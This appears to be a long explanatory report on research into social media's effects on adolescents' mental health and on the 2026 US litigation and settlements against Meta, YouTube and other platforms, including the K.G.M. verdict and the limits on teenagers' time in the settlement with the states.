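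In *Social media is harming adolescents*, Haidt and Rausch (2026) split the dispute into two questions. The "product safety question" is whether ordinary use puts a young person at substantially higher risk of mental illness or serious harm. The "historical trends question" is whether social media caused much of the decline in a generation's mental health. They answer yes to both but accept that the second is harder to prove.

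The dispute is partly about how to describe the correlation between adolescents' use of digital technology and their well-being. In 2019 Orben and Przybylski calculated that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Haidt and Rausch prefer to cite a study of 10,904 British 14-year-olds. Those who spent at least five hours a day on social media were about twice as likely to meet the criteria for depression as those who spent less than one hour.

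Both kinds of statement can be true of the same data. Suppose that 200 girls in a group of 1,000 are heavy users. If 60 of the heavy users (30%) and 120 of the others (15%) are depressed, heavy users have twice the risk. Yet heavy use explains only 2.4% of the variation in who is depressed, because most heavy users are not depressed and most of the depressed girls are not heavy users. Doctors tend to care about the doubled risk, but they are right to do so only if heavy use causes it.

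The choice of outcome also matters. In a 2022 analysis of 226 studies, Jeff Hancock and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.01) between social media use and a combined measure of well-being. Haidt and Rausch point out that the same analysis found correlations of 0.13 with depression and 0.18 with anxiety, which the combined measure diluted by including outcomes such as social well-being. This is a good argument about mental illness, but a less persuasive one about social media's overall effect on people's lives, where benefits to friendship should count too.

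### Which comes first

In a 2024 review of Haidt's book in *Nature*, Odgers wrote that studies that follow people over time suggest "young people who already have mental-health problems use such platforms more often". Haidt and Rausch reply that the studies she cited do not show this. They describe newer research in which heavier use predicted later symptoms, including a study of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15, but acknowledge that some studies find effects in both directions.

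Neither side should rely heavily on non-experimental evidence. Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own participants and compared the results with those from the randomised trial. The non-experimental estimates were wrong in unpredictable ways and sometimes had the wrong sign, even when the methods followed the same people over time. The participants were adults, but there is no obvious reason the methods would work better on teenagers.

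Mark Zuckerberg has repeatedly said that the academic evidence is only correlational, according to *The Case Against Social Media*, a post on Haidt's site After Babel. That is no longer true, because there are now dozens of randomised trials, and the dispute is now over how large the effects are.

Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found that cutting down on social media had an average benefit of 0.088 standard deviations. The plausible range, from −0.018 to 0.197, included zero, and he concluded that the results undermined claims of causation. Haidt and Rausch object that he mixed breaks of a day or two with much longer ones and included some studies that did not reduce social media use at all. When other researchers split his data by length, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse (by 0.175) and longer ones made them feel better (by 0.156). Haidt and Rausch suggest that short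 breaks cause something like withdrawal, though people might simply miss their friends. The split was made after the results were known, so the pattern is better treated as a hypothesis than as proof.

They also cite a newer analysis of 32 trials with larger effects. The table sets the main estimates side by side.

| Evidence | People or responses | Estimated harm from use, or benefit from stopping (SD) |
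|---|---|---|
| Facebook's arrival at colleges | about 360,000 | 0.085 |
| Leaving Facebook, 2020 | 17,802 | 0.060 |
| Leaving Instagram, 2020 | 13,480 | 0.041 |
| Ferguson's 27 experiments | | 0.088 |
| 32 newer and older trials, depression | 5,544 | 0.19 |
| The same trials, anxiety | 5,544 in all | 0.28 |

Ferguson took his estimate as evidence against a causal effect, but it is larger than the estimate from the biggest trial, whose researchers consider the effect real. The conclusions differ because the biggest trial was precise enough to rule out zero. The 32 trials produced the highest figures, but they averaged only about 170 participants each. Small trials that find little or no effect often go unpublished, so the average of the 32 is probably too high. Stopping for several weeks probably improves the average person's mood by 0.05 to 0.2 standard deviations, with the best evidence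 near the bottom of that range.

Whether that is small depends on how many people it affects. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026) describes the research group HLI's argument that an effect of 0.09 could add up to substantial harm across millions of young users. Haidt and Rausch go further and estimate the effect on depression. They treat scores below 41 as probable depression on a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7. About 7.7% of people fall below that line. If everyone's score rose by 0.22 standard deviations, the share would drop to about 5%, a fall of roughly one third. The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on the figure of 0.22. With the 0.060 from the 2020 Facebook trial, the share falls by only about a tenth, which would still be a great many people. Both calculations assume that everyone benefits equally and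 that the gain lasts.

### Other countries and other causes

An answer to the historical trends question must also hold outside the United States. Haidt and Rausch report that life satisfaction among 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. But *Happiness and Social Media* (2026), a summary of the report in which their chapter appears, notes that young people's happiness has not declined relative to adults' in the rest of the world, where social media is equally common. The largest falls have been in English-speaking countries and Western Europe.

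These findings use different measures and do not strictly conflict, but they suggest that social media is at most one cause among several, or that its effects depend on the society around it. *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) compares social media use with teenagers' sense of belonging at school. For girls in Britain and Ireland, moving from a low to a high sense of belonging is associated with a gain in life satisfaction four times as large as moving from high to low social media use. Across 47 countries, the gain is six times as large. These are correlations, and unhappiness may itself make girls feel less at home at school.

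Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide the product safety question as a civil jury would, on the balance of probabilities. In their view, wrongly restricting social media would do little harm, because children would only have to wait until they were 16, while wrongly permitting it could be catastrophic. A critic could reply that 74% of American teenagers say social media makes them feel more connected to their friends' lives, and 52% say it makes them feel accepted or supported. Haidt and Rausch set these benefits aside because teenagers would report benefits from alcohol too. That may be fair when deciding whether a product is dangerous, but a court deciding whether its design is defective would often have to weigh the benefits as well.

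### Sleep and vulnerable users

Lost sleep is the easiest to explain of the ways an app could damage someone's health. In a Pew Research Center survey, 45% of American teenagers, including half of the girls, said social media hurts their sleep. In a trial with 220 distressed people aged 17 to 25, those who cut their use to an hour a day for three weeks slept better and became less depressed and anxious. The trial can't show whether better sleep caused the improvement in mood, but it plausibly helped.

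If social media harms mental health largely through lost sleep, the 2020 deactivation trial would tend to miss that harm, because someone who gives up Instagram and watches YouTube in bed instead is no better rested. The trial's participants also chose to join, and fewer than 1% of the people Meta invited finished it.

The evidence on who is most vulnerable is patchy. Leaving Instagram improved the mood of women aged 18 to 24 by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice the improvement in any other group. Leaving Facebook helped people over 35 most, which fits poorly with the idea that the young are always at greater risk. In the 2018 trial, people who started out unhappier gained more from leaving, but there was no clear difference in the 2020 trial. Allcott and colleagues had not specified their age and sex groups in advance, so the result for young women needs to be replicated. None of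 the participants was under 18.

### Whole peer groups

Haidt and Rausch argue that trials of this kind understate the harm because each participant quits alone while their friends stay on the apps. The college students who would have paid to remove TikTok from their whole campus seem to agree. If a whole group of friends quit, they might spend more time together in person.

Studies of whole communities should capture these effects. Haidt and Rausch cite research from Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after fast internet arrived, especially among young women. But broadband also brings games, pornography and streaming, so it is an imprecise measure of social media use. An American study of an earlier period, 2000 to 2008, found that broadband improved mental health, apparently because it helped local economies.

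The college study is a cleaner test of peer effects, because Facebook reached nearly everyone on a campus at once. Its effect of 0.085 was about 40% larger than the effect of individuals leaving Facebook on their own in 2020. The difference leaves some room for peer effects, but it is much smaller than one would expect if they were several times as important as individual use. The comparison is rough because the two studies tested different versions of Facebook on different people 16 years apart. Students in 2005 had also grown up without social media, and may have kept habits of meeting in person that later teenagers never formed.

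CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* describes plans for further trials of individuals, in which more than 8,000 people in 23 countries will cut their social media use for two weeks. This follows pilots with 894 people in three countries. The trials should help explain why trends differ around the world, but two weeks is short, and they will not test what happens when whole friendship groups log off.

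Australia is attempting something closer to that. Since December 2025, its law has required large platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. In January 2026, the government said platforms had shut off about 4.7 million accounts. This early figure is an incomplete measure of compliance, because one child may have had several accounts and may since have opened another with a false age.

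Measuring the ban's effect on mental health is harder. The ban began nationwide on the same day, so researchers have no comparison group of Australian children of the same age. They can compare Australia with other countries, or 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds, but the older group's social lives will change too if their younger friends leave the apps. If the children's mood does not improve, that could mean social media was never the problem, or that most of them found a way around the ban.

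### Harm from use and harm from optimisation

Almost all of this research compares having an app with not having it. That comparison can show that an app is harmful, but not that engagement optimisation causes the harm. Testing that claim requires comparing the app as the company tuned it with a version tuned less aggressively.

The college study suggests that Facebook harmed students even though it had no ranked feed, autoplay or infinite scroll at the time. The harm probably came from students comparing themselves with classmates, which any site full of flattering profiles would allow. Many of the worst harms on Haidt and Rausch's list, such as sexual blackmail and drug dealing, likewise come from strangers who can contact children. These may well be design failures, but most are not caused by tuning a product to hold attention.

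Ranking could make comparison worse by picking out the most enviable posts, and features that prolong use could reduce sleep. Both effects are plausible, but neither has been tested in a good long trial with teenagers. The experiment that switched ranking on for users of X found no change in life satisfaction after seven weeks. In the 2020 deactivation trial, heavy users did not clearly gain more from leaving than light users, which fits poorly with the theory that each extra minute does a little more damage.

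Direct evidence may be scarce because the effect is too small to detect without a very large trial. If harm is proportional to minutes of use, and self-control problems cause 31% of use (the estimate from the 2020 phone experiment), then eliminating that overuse would bring roughly 31% of the benefit of leaving Facebook, or about 0.019 standard deviations. A simple trial would need around 90,000 people to detect an effect of that size reliably, and Allcott and colleagues had to invite 10.6 million Facebook users to get fewer than 20,000. The effect could be larger if late-night scrolling causes most of the harm.

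A platform could do it far more cheaply by adding a few questions about mood and sleep to the year-long comparison that the Knight-Georgetown report recommends.

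## The first jury verdict, against Meta and YouTube

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury became the first in the United States to reach a verdict on a claim of social media addiction. It found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman from Chico, California, whom the court called K.G.M. Nobody has yet run an experiment large enough to isolate the harm that engagement optimisation does to teenagers, but a civil jury has to decide one person's case on whatever evidence the two sides bring.

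K.G.M. sued in July 2023, according to Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era of Social Media Platform Liability*. Her case was a bellwether, a test case tried first so that both sides in many similar lawsuits can see how juries respond. Bansal (2026) counts more than 3,000 cases in the Los Angeles group, all under Judge Carolyn Kuhl, and a similar number in a federal group (*Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with K.G.M. before her trial began.

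### The plaintiff and the features she blamed

K.G.M. told the jury that she started using YouTube at six. News reports disagree about how old she was when she joined Instagram. Huamani and Ortutay, in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*, say nine, while Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) gives her age as 11. Both ages are below Instagram's minimum of 13. She said she was on social media "all day long" as a child, withdrew from family and friends, and ran to the school bathroom to check how many likes her posts had. She developed depression and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance that other people barely notice. She testified that during this time she constantly compared herself with others and used beauty filters on her photos.

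Her lawyers blamed infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications, recommendations and beauty filters, and called the result a "digital casino". Most of these features could do harm by keeping a child on the app or bringing her back to it. A beauty filter doesn't obviously prolong a visit, but it may change what a child thinks of her own face. The case combined a claim about compulsive use with one about appearance. Experiments on single features, such as the Netflix autoplay study, are relevant only to the claim about compulsive use.

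The jury also saw internal Meta documents. According to one, if the company wanted to "win big with teens", it had to "bring them in as tweens". According to another, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to rival apps. These documents are good evidence that Meta wanted very young users and knew it had some below its own age limit, but weaker evidence that it knew Instagram was making them ill. For that, K.G.M.'s lead trial lawyer, Mark Lanier, relied on other documents, which he said showed that senior people at both companies knew of the harm.

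Mark Zuckerberg testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority, and asked why people would "keep using the product" if they were having a bad experience. They may keep using it because they find it hard to stop. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, many participants gave up money to keep a lock on apps they still used. Those participants were adults, and an 11-year-old probably finds it harder to stop.

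### The defence that her troubles had other causes

Meta argued that K.G.M.'s suffering had other causes. Her medical records indicated emotional and physical abuse at home, and the company said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University and a long-standing defender of Section 230, says there was also some evidence that social media helped her cope. Outside the Beltway's *Social Media ‘Addiction’ Verdict* quotes his prediction that most other plaintiffs will also have traumas that the companies can cite.

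The therapists' silence is some evidence against the plaintiff's claim, though a therapist treating an abused child might never have asked about Instagram. The abuse is harder to interpret, because it could explain her depression on its own, or it could have driven her to the app and made her more vulnerable to harm from it. American injury law generally holds a defendant responsible for the harm it causes to an unusually fragile person, even if someone less fragile would not have been hurt. But the plaintiff must still prove that the defendant caused some of the harm, and studies of average effects, which researchers still dispute, cannot prove that for one woman.

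YouTube's defence was that it resembles television more than social media, and that K.G.M.'s use fell as she got older. Its records showed that she had watched YouTube Shorts, the part of the service with infinite scroll, for an average of about one minute a day since it launched in 2020, or roughly 30 hours in more than five years. She was already 14 or 15 when Shorts appeared, so infinite scroll cannot explain how YouTube affected her as a small child. The case against YouTube had to rest mainly on autoplay, recommendations and notifications.

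### Why the jury decided on negligence

Kuhl did not ask the jury to decide whether social media apps are defective products. She had dismissed the strict liability claims in the Los Angeles cases in October 2023, while allowing negligence claims to continue. Michigan Public describes the verdict as the first finding by a jury that the apps are defective products, which is a fair description of the plaintiffs' broader argument but not of the question the jury answered.

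She reasoned that a social media service is not a tangible object, and that what it does to its users is better understood as a course of conduct, carried out through algorithms, which is a matter for negligence law. She also thought it hard to weigh a design's risks against its benefits when nobody can easily define what a social network has to do. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in charge of the federal cases, assessed the apps feature by feature and let some product liability claims proceed.

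Without strict liability, K.G.M. had to prove that the companies had been careless, not only that their apps were dangerous, so her case relied more on the internal documents.

The jury answered four main questions about each company.

1. Was it negligent in designing or operating its platform?
2. Was that negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.?
3. Did it know, or should it have known, that the platform was likely to be dangerous to minors, and did its failure to give an adequate warning contribute to the harm?
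4. Did it act with malice, oppression or fraud?

The second question largely explains why the defence failed. In California, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than trivial or remote. It need not be the only cause or the biggest. If a man smoked and also worked with asbestos, both can be substantial factors in his lung cancer. Jurors could therefore accept everything Meta said about K.G.M.'s home and still find against the company.

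The news reports leave part of the third question unanswered. A warning prevents harm only if someone reads it and acts on it. A six-year-old will do neither, so a useful warning would have had to reach her parents. Many adults already know that these apps are hard to put down, but fewer would know what a company's own research had found about children.

The fourth question concerned malice, which includes a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. A plaintiff has to prove malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities that applies to the rest of the case. The jury's "yes" made punitive damages possible, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim.

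### Ten votes to two, and $6 million

The jury of seven women and five men deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days. Nine of the twelve had to agree on each claim, and Huamani and Ortutay report that the same two jurors consistently voted against holding the companies liable.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and, after a short second hearing, another $3 million in punitive damages. It put 70% of the responsibility on Meta and 30% on YouTube, so Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million. These shares add up to 100%, so they only divide responsibility between the two companies and don't measure how much of K.G.M.'s suffering came from social media and how much from her home.

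Lanier had asked for more. He showed the jurors a jar of M&Ms, each representing a billion dollars of the companies' worth, and told them to "talk to Meta in Meta money". One juror said afterwards that they had wanted the companies "to feel it". In the second quarter of 2026, Meta earned $4.2 million in advertising revenue about every nine minutes.

The companies have more to fear from the other lawsuits. Their total exposure is roughly

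number of cases × chance of losing each × average award

With 3,000 cases and an average award of $6 million, the defendants would owe $18 billion if they lost every case and $900 million if they lost 5%. One verdict hardly narrows that range, because plaintiffs with only a 5% chance of winning each case would still have that chance of winning the first. K.G.M. was also not necessarily a typical case. Huamani and Ortutay say the test cases were randomly selected, but Goldman says the court and the parties used many criteria to choose them.

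### Section 230 and the line between design and content

In 1996, Congress passed Section 230, which generally shields platforms from liability for their users' posts. If someone posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the author but not Facebook. The law also protects a company's decisions about which posts to remove. Without it, a company hosting billions of posts might have to check each one for legal risk or stop hosting them.

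K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that the way the companies had built the apps, rather than any particular post or video, encouraged compulsive use. In a pretrial ruling in November 2025, Kuhl allowed that claim to go to a jury, according to R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech*.

In a hypothetical case, a 13-year-old watches videos about extreme dieting until three in the morning and becomes ill. If her parents sue because the company failed to remove the videos, Section 230 almost certainly blocks the claim. If they sue because autoplay and a midnight notification kept her awake, their claim would be the same if she had been watching cookery videos. If they sue because the recommendation program detected that she lingered on dieting videos and showed her more of them, the claim concerns both design and content, and courts are most likely to disagree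 about claims of this kind.

The plaintiffs had a precedent from 2021, when a federal appeals court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed how fast a user was moving. Their sons had died in a car crash at very high speed, and the parents said the filter had encouraged the speeding. Their claim did not depend on anything anyone had posted.

Feeds are a harder case because they exist to deliver other people's posts. Gonzalez Rogers held in 2023 that Section 230 barred design claims over endless feeds and engagement-driven recommendations, but not claims that the companies had failed to warn of the risks. Kuhl, however, let a jury hear about both features. The federal court and a Massachusetts court also reached nearly opposite conclusions about claims against Meta, according to *Design based lawsuits against platform companies reveal fault lines*, by EPIC, an American privacy group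 that favours the narrower reading of Section 230.

In K.G.M.'s trial, Kuhl told jurors to disregard the content K.G.M. had seen. This was difficult in practice, and the companies' lawyers repeatedly objected that questions were straying into content. At the end of Zuckerberg's testimony, Lanier and his colleagues held up a 35-foot collage of selfies that K.G.M. had posted on Instagram, many of them filtered. Jurors could treat the collage as evidence of compulsive posting, but it also showed them the content of her posts.

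### If every post were dull

The best-known objection to the plaintiffs' distinction is a thought experiment in Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026). Masnick imagines that every video on Instagram shows paint drying, while the scrolling, autoplay, recommendations and notifications stay the same. He argues that nobody would become addicted or sue. He concludes that the features are not harmful in themselves, and that a lawsuit over them is really about the content they deliver.

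He is surely right about the paint, but a harm can depend on two things together. A slot machine that never paid out wouldn't hook anyone either, but gamblers would still be safer with a machine that made them wait between spins.

The plaintiffs answered that K.G.M.'s harm came from the apps' design and did not depend on which posts they showed. Kuhl later found enough evidence for a jury to blame Meta's features "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared". On this view, many different selections of interesting posts would have done the same damage, even if boring ones would not have.

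A fairer test keeps the content the same and removes the feature. The Netflix study did almost exactly that, and people with the same catalogue watched less once autoplay was off. So autoplay itself affects at least how long people watch. Nobody can run the test as cleanly on recommendations, because recommendations work by changing which posts people see.

The type of injury also matters to a design claim. The harm from lost sleep doesn't depend on which posts kept a child awake. But K.G.M. linked her body dysmorphia to comparing herself with others, which depends on what they posted. The filters are a better target for a design claim because Meta supplied them itself.

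Goldman's objection goes deeper than the thought experiment. In Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed* he says that social media companies are publishers of content, and that decisions about gathering, arranging and delivering it are publishing decisions. He predicts that plaintiffs who can attack the design of a service will always do so, which would leave Section 230 with little to protect. A newspaper editor who puts a story on the front page is certainly making an editorial choice, and a ranking algorithm makes a similar one billions of times a day. (The companies also argue that the First Amendment protects these choices.)

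Another expert in the same article replies that Section 230 was meant to spare companies the crushing burden of moderating content, and that a claim against a particular feature imposes no such burden. This suggests a workable test: whether a company could do what the plaintiff demands without looking at any posts. It could turn off autoplay for children, stop notifications at night or publish a warning, but to stop recommending dieting videos to anxious girls it would first have to find the videos. By that test, Section 230 would allow much of K.G.M.'s case, but her complaint about recommendations is doubtful.

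Even a sensible line between design and content would leave small forums with higher legal fees. Section 230 helps them mostly because it can get a lawsuit dismissed early. Arguments over whether a feature is design or content tend to continue through the exchange of documents and into a trial, and Masnick fears that smaller sites couldn't afford to defend even a case they would win. Negligence law gives them some protection, since a hobbyist's forum that shows the newest posts first would rarely look careless, but the forum would still have to pay its lawyers.

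### The refusal to overturn the verdict, and Meta's appeal

On 9 June 2026 Kuhl refused Meta and Google's requests to set the verdict aside or order a new trial. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* quotes her 26-page ruling, in which she found "substantial evidence" that design features had caused K.G.M.'s harms and that YouTube had features that would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction". *Court Denies Meta and Google’s Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), by K.G.M.'s lawyers at the Social Media Victims Law Center, quotes further passages in which Kuhl found that Meta had never given adequate warnings and upheld the punitive damages.

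Kuhl's finding of substantial evidence means only that a reasonable jury could have reached this verdict, whether or not she would have reached it herself. On Section 230, she repeated a view she had already taken several times.

Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame for social media addiction* (2026), and Google said YouTube planned to appeal too. Meta's appeal was still pending in early November. Appeal courts generally defer to a jury on facts but decide questions of law afresh, so Section 230 gives the companies a better chance than the argument about K.G.M.'s childhood. A published ruling in their favour would bind Kuhl and could end many of the Los Angeles cases, though not the federal ones.

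### Why there has been no second verdict

The next plaintiff, a Florida boy called R.K.C. in court papers, reached confidential settlements with YouTube, TikTok and Snap. On 22 July, days before jury selection, he dropped his case against Meta, which paid him nothing.

His claim against Meta looked weak. According to Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026), Meta's lawyers said that he had opened his Instagram and Facebook accounts only about six months before suing, and had averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. The design theory works best for the heaviest users, and it is hard to blame infinite scroll for injuring someone who used the apps so little. Jessica Nall, a technology lawyer, points out that such a plaintiff may have to blame harmful content instead, which brings back the Section 230 defence.

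The next trial combined the cases of K.D.B., an 18-year-old from Mississippi, and S.J., a 16-year-old from Illinois. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media addiction claims* (2026) lists endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's streaks, among the features they blamed. YouTube and TikTok had settled weeks earlier. Jury selection began on 28 October, and Meta settled with K.D.B. two days later, which left Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, before opening statements. The terms are confidential.

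| Plaintiff | Meta | YouTube | TikTok | Snap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.G.M. | Lost, $4.2 million | Lost, $1.8 million | Settled | Settled |
| R.K.C. | Case dropped, no payment | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| K.D.B. and S.J. | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled |
| Breathitt County schools | Settled, $9 million | Settled, $2.01 million | Settled, $8 million | Settled, $8 million |

Bansal's interviewees disagree about what explains this pattern. Sarah Gardner, a child safety campaigner and critic of Snap, thinks the company feared what its internal documents would reveal. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks the companies have decent arguments on causation but are settling cases they might have won because they don't trust juries to accept those arguments. Both explanations are plausible, and it's hard to choose between them because the settlement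 terms are secret. A large payment would suggest that a company expected to lose, but it might have paid a small amount just to avoid the cost of a trial.

Settlements also defeat much of the purpose of test cases. They set no precedent, defendants admit no fault, and when the terms are confidential, other plaintiffs cannot compare the amounts. Kuhl expects another group of trials in 2027.

### The school districts

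School districts want the companies to pay for the counselling and other services that they say social media has made necessary. Kuhl's court dismissed the districts' suits in 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*), but others continued before Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland. The first to approach trial came from the Breathitt County school district in rural Kentucky, which has fewer than 2,000 students. All four companies settled in May 2026, a month before the trial date, for a total of $27 million, or more than $13,500 per student.

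In November YouTube reached a much larger agreement in principle. Claims Journal's *YouTube Finalizing Multibillion-Dollar Settlement With Schools Over Social Media Addiction Claims* (2026) reports that YouTube would pay about $3 billion to school districts nationwide and add safeguards for teenagers. The deal requires a majority of the districts to sign up and would take a few months to complete. If the roughly 1,600 districts that have sued split the money equally, each would get about $1.9 million, close to what the tiny Breathitt district received from YouTube. A large district would then get far less per student than Breathitt did.

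*Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026) examines YouTube's contract with Breathitt, which Boninger obtained through a public records request. The release of claims in it may matter more than the money. The district gave up future as well as past claims arising from its students' use of Google products, including Chromebooks, Google Search and an educational version of the Gemini chatbot, none of which had been at issue in the lawsuit. Boninger argues that the district also tied its schools more closely to Google. The terms of the national deal are mostly still private, and may be better for districts. But if other districts sign the same release, they will lose a way to make Google fix a dangerous design they discover later.

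In the next school trial, due to start in February 2027, a district in Tucson, Arizona, with about 40,000 students will face Meta, TikTok and Snap. Causation will be a different question there, because the district is claiming for costs spread over thousands of students, whereas K.G.M. had to prove what the apps did to her. A small average effect on mood is weak evidence about any one teenager, but it would be much more useful to the district, provided its lawyers can connect that effect to the design of the apps and then to the district's costs.

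## The 2026 settlement between Meta and the states

State attorneys general could sue for deception without proving an injury, unlike K.G.M. and the school districts. Meta settled on 26 August 2026, in the second week of a trial on such a claim. It agreed to pay at least $12 billion over ten years and to limit how long American teenagers can use Instagram and Facebook. The other parties were 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Announces Historic Settlement with Meta Platforms Inc* (2026).

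### Deception and children's data

The states sued in October 2023, and their case went to Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in charge of the federal lawsuits. The states alleged that Meta had used its platforms to ensnare young people and then misled the public about the risks, in breach of state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. They also alleged that Meta had collected personal data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, which the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act forbids. The Star's *Factbox-What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026) reports that the trial covered the consumer claims of California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey and the privacy claims of 29 states.

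A state suing a company for deception mainly needs to show that the company's public statements contradicted its own evidence. If a company advertises a heater as unable to overheat, although its own tests show that one in a thousand does, the state can rely on the advert and the test results, whereas a family whose curtains burned must prove that the heater started the fire. The states could similarly compare Meta's public statements with internal research such as Project Mercury. Even a small average effect in that research helps their case, because it shows that a risk existed. Section 230 is also less of an obstacle, because the claim is about Meta's own statements, not its users' posts.

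Deception is also hard to prove, because executives tend to speak in general terms, such as calling safety a priority. A company that keeps quiet about a study it considers flawed is not necessarily being deceptive either. The privacy claim is simpler because it depends largely on whether Meta knew that younger children had accounts. K.G.M.'s jury saw internal documents about 11-year-olds that bear directly on that question.

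### The trial in Oakland

The trial opened on 18 August, and the court expected it to last through October. The first witness was Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta who had worked on child safety. He testified that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of protecting children (Ruwitch, 2026, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*). A description of a company's culture is partly opinion, and George Volichenko's testimony that month about the break prompt was more specific.

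Adam Mosseri, who now runs Instagram, testified on 25 August. Associated Press' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports that he defended Instagram's safety record and objected to a lawyer's emphasis on how few young people used a feature that encourages breaks. Low use of an optional feature is poor evidence about how a default would work, because it could mean that teenagers don't want breaks or that they never opened the settings menu.

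Meta signed the settlement on the day Mosseri began testifying, after more than two years of negotiations with the states. The jury never heard from Mark Zuckerberg and gave no verdict, so no court has decided whether Meta deceived the public in these states. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that James Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, attributed Meta's decision to settle to the evidence emerging at the trial and to pending legislation in California.

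### New Mexico's own case

New Mexico's separate lawsuit had also recently shown how much losing could cost Meta. The case chiefly concerned the sexual exploitation of children on Meta's apps and the company's claims about safety, and a jury awarded the state $375 million. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* describes the verdict as a finding that Meta hid the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused.

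On 6 August, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million for a programme to address the youth mental health crisis. *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the order dealt with the state's claim of public nuisance, which means interfering with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean water. Courts usually order the defendant to stop the nuisance or pay to clean it up. The judge also ordered new safeguards for children and likened the platforms to factories, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The comparison fits the claim because a polluting factory is a classic public nuisance.

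New Mexico's two awards total $942 million, or about six days of Meta's 2025 profit, which was about $60 billion (Associated Press, *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review*, 2026). But they amount to roughly $440 for each of the state's 2.1 million or so residents, while the national settlement guarantees California about $39 per resident. A state that goes to trial risks getting nothing, and an appeal court can cut or overturn an award, but the gap suggests that Meta had good reason to avoid more verdicts like New Mexico's.

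A later New Mexico case, separate from the child safety case, concerned whether Meta had deceived Facebook users about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that a jury found 43,899,720 violations, each carrying a penalty of up to $5,000, for a maximum of $219 billion. In October the judge reduced this to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Unlike an injury award, which depends on how badly someone was hurt, these penalties depend on the number of violations, so they can become very large when a company has millions of users.

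### Limits on teenagers' time

The settlement was a consent judgment, an agreement that a judge signs and can enforce. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) describes its terms in detail. The first phase sets these rules for users aged 13 to 17.

| Feature | First-phase rule |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours in total across Instagram and Facebook |
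| Night | No access from midnight to 6 a.m. |
| Notifications | Off from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and mostly off from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year |
| Pauses | At 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, plus a notice after 15 minutes without a break |
| Like counts | Hidden on the user's own posts and everyone else's |
| Face filters | None that imitate cosmetic surgery |

Messaging and the settings menu stay available at all hours. Teenagers can lower the daily time limit, but only a parent who supervises the account through Meta's tools can raise it. Teenagers also need a parent's permission to use the apps at night or bring back like counts. When a parent raises the limit, Meta must first ask how long the change should last: one day, a week, 30 days or until someone changes it back. The last option makes it easy for a parent who is tired of arguing to raise the limit indefinitely.

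Opening a second account should not increase a teenager's allowance, because all of their accounts share it. Meta must look for accounts that the user has not linked, using clues such as phone numbers and device identifiers.

### One teenager's day

Imagine a 15-year-old on a school day in March 2027, when these rules should be in force. Her parents have left the defaults alone.

| Time | What she does | Minutes | Counted so far | What happens |
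|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.30 a.m. | Scrolls Instagram | 20 | 20 | A notice appears after 15 minutes |
| 12.30 p.m. | Scrolls at lunch | 10 | 30 | The app works, but most notifications are off |
| 3.30 p.m. | Messages friends | 35 | 30 | The time does not count |
| 5 p.m. | Watches short videos | 30 | 60 | A notice, then the first pause |
| 7 p.m. | Scrolls Facebook | 30 | 90 | A notice, then the second pause |
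| 8.30 p.m. | Scrolls Instagram | 30 | 120 | A notice, then the feed closes |
| 9.15 p.m. | Watches a 25-minute video | 25 | 120 | The time does not count |
| 11.15 p.m. | Messages friends | 30 | 120 | Messages still work, but her phone no longer alerts her to them |

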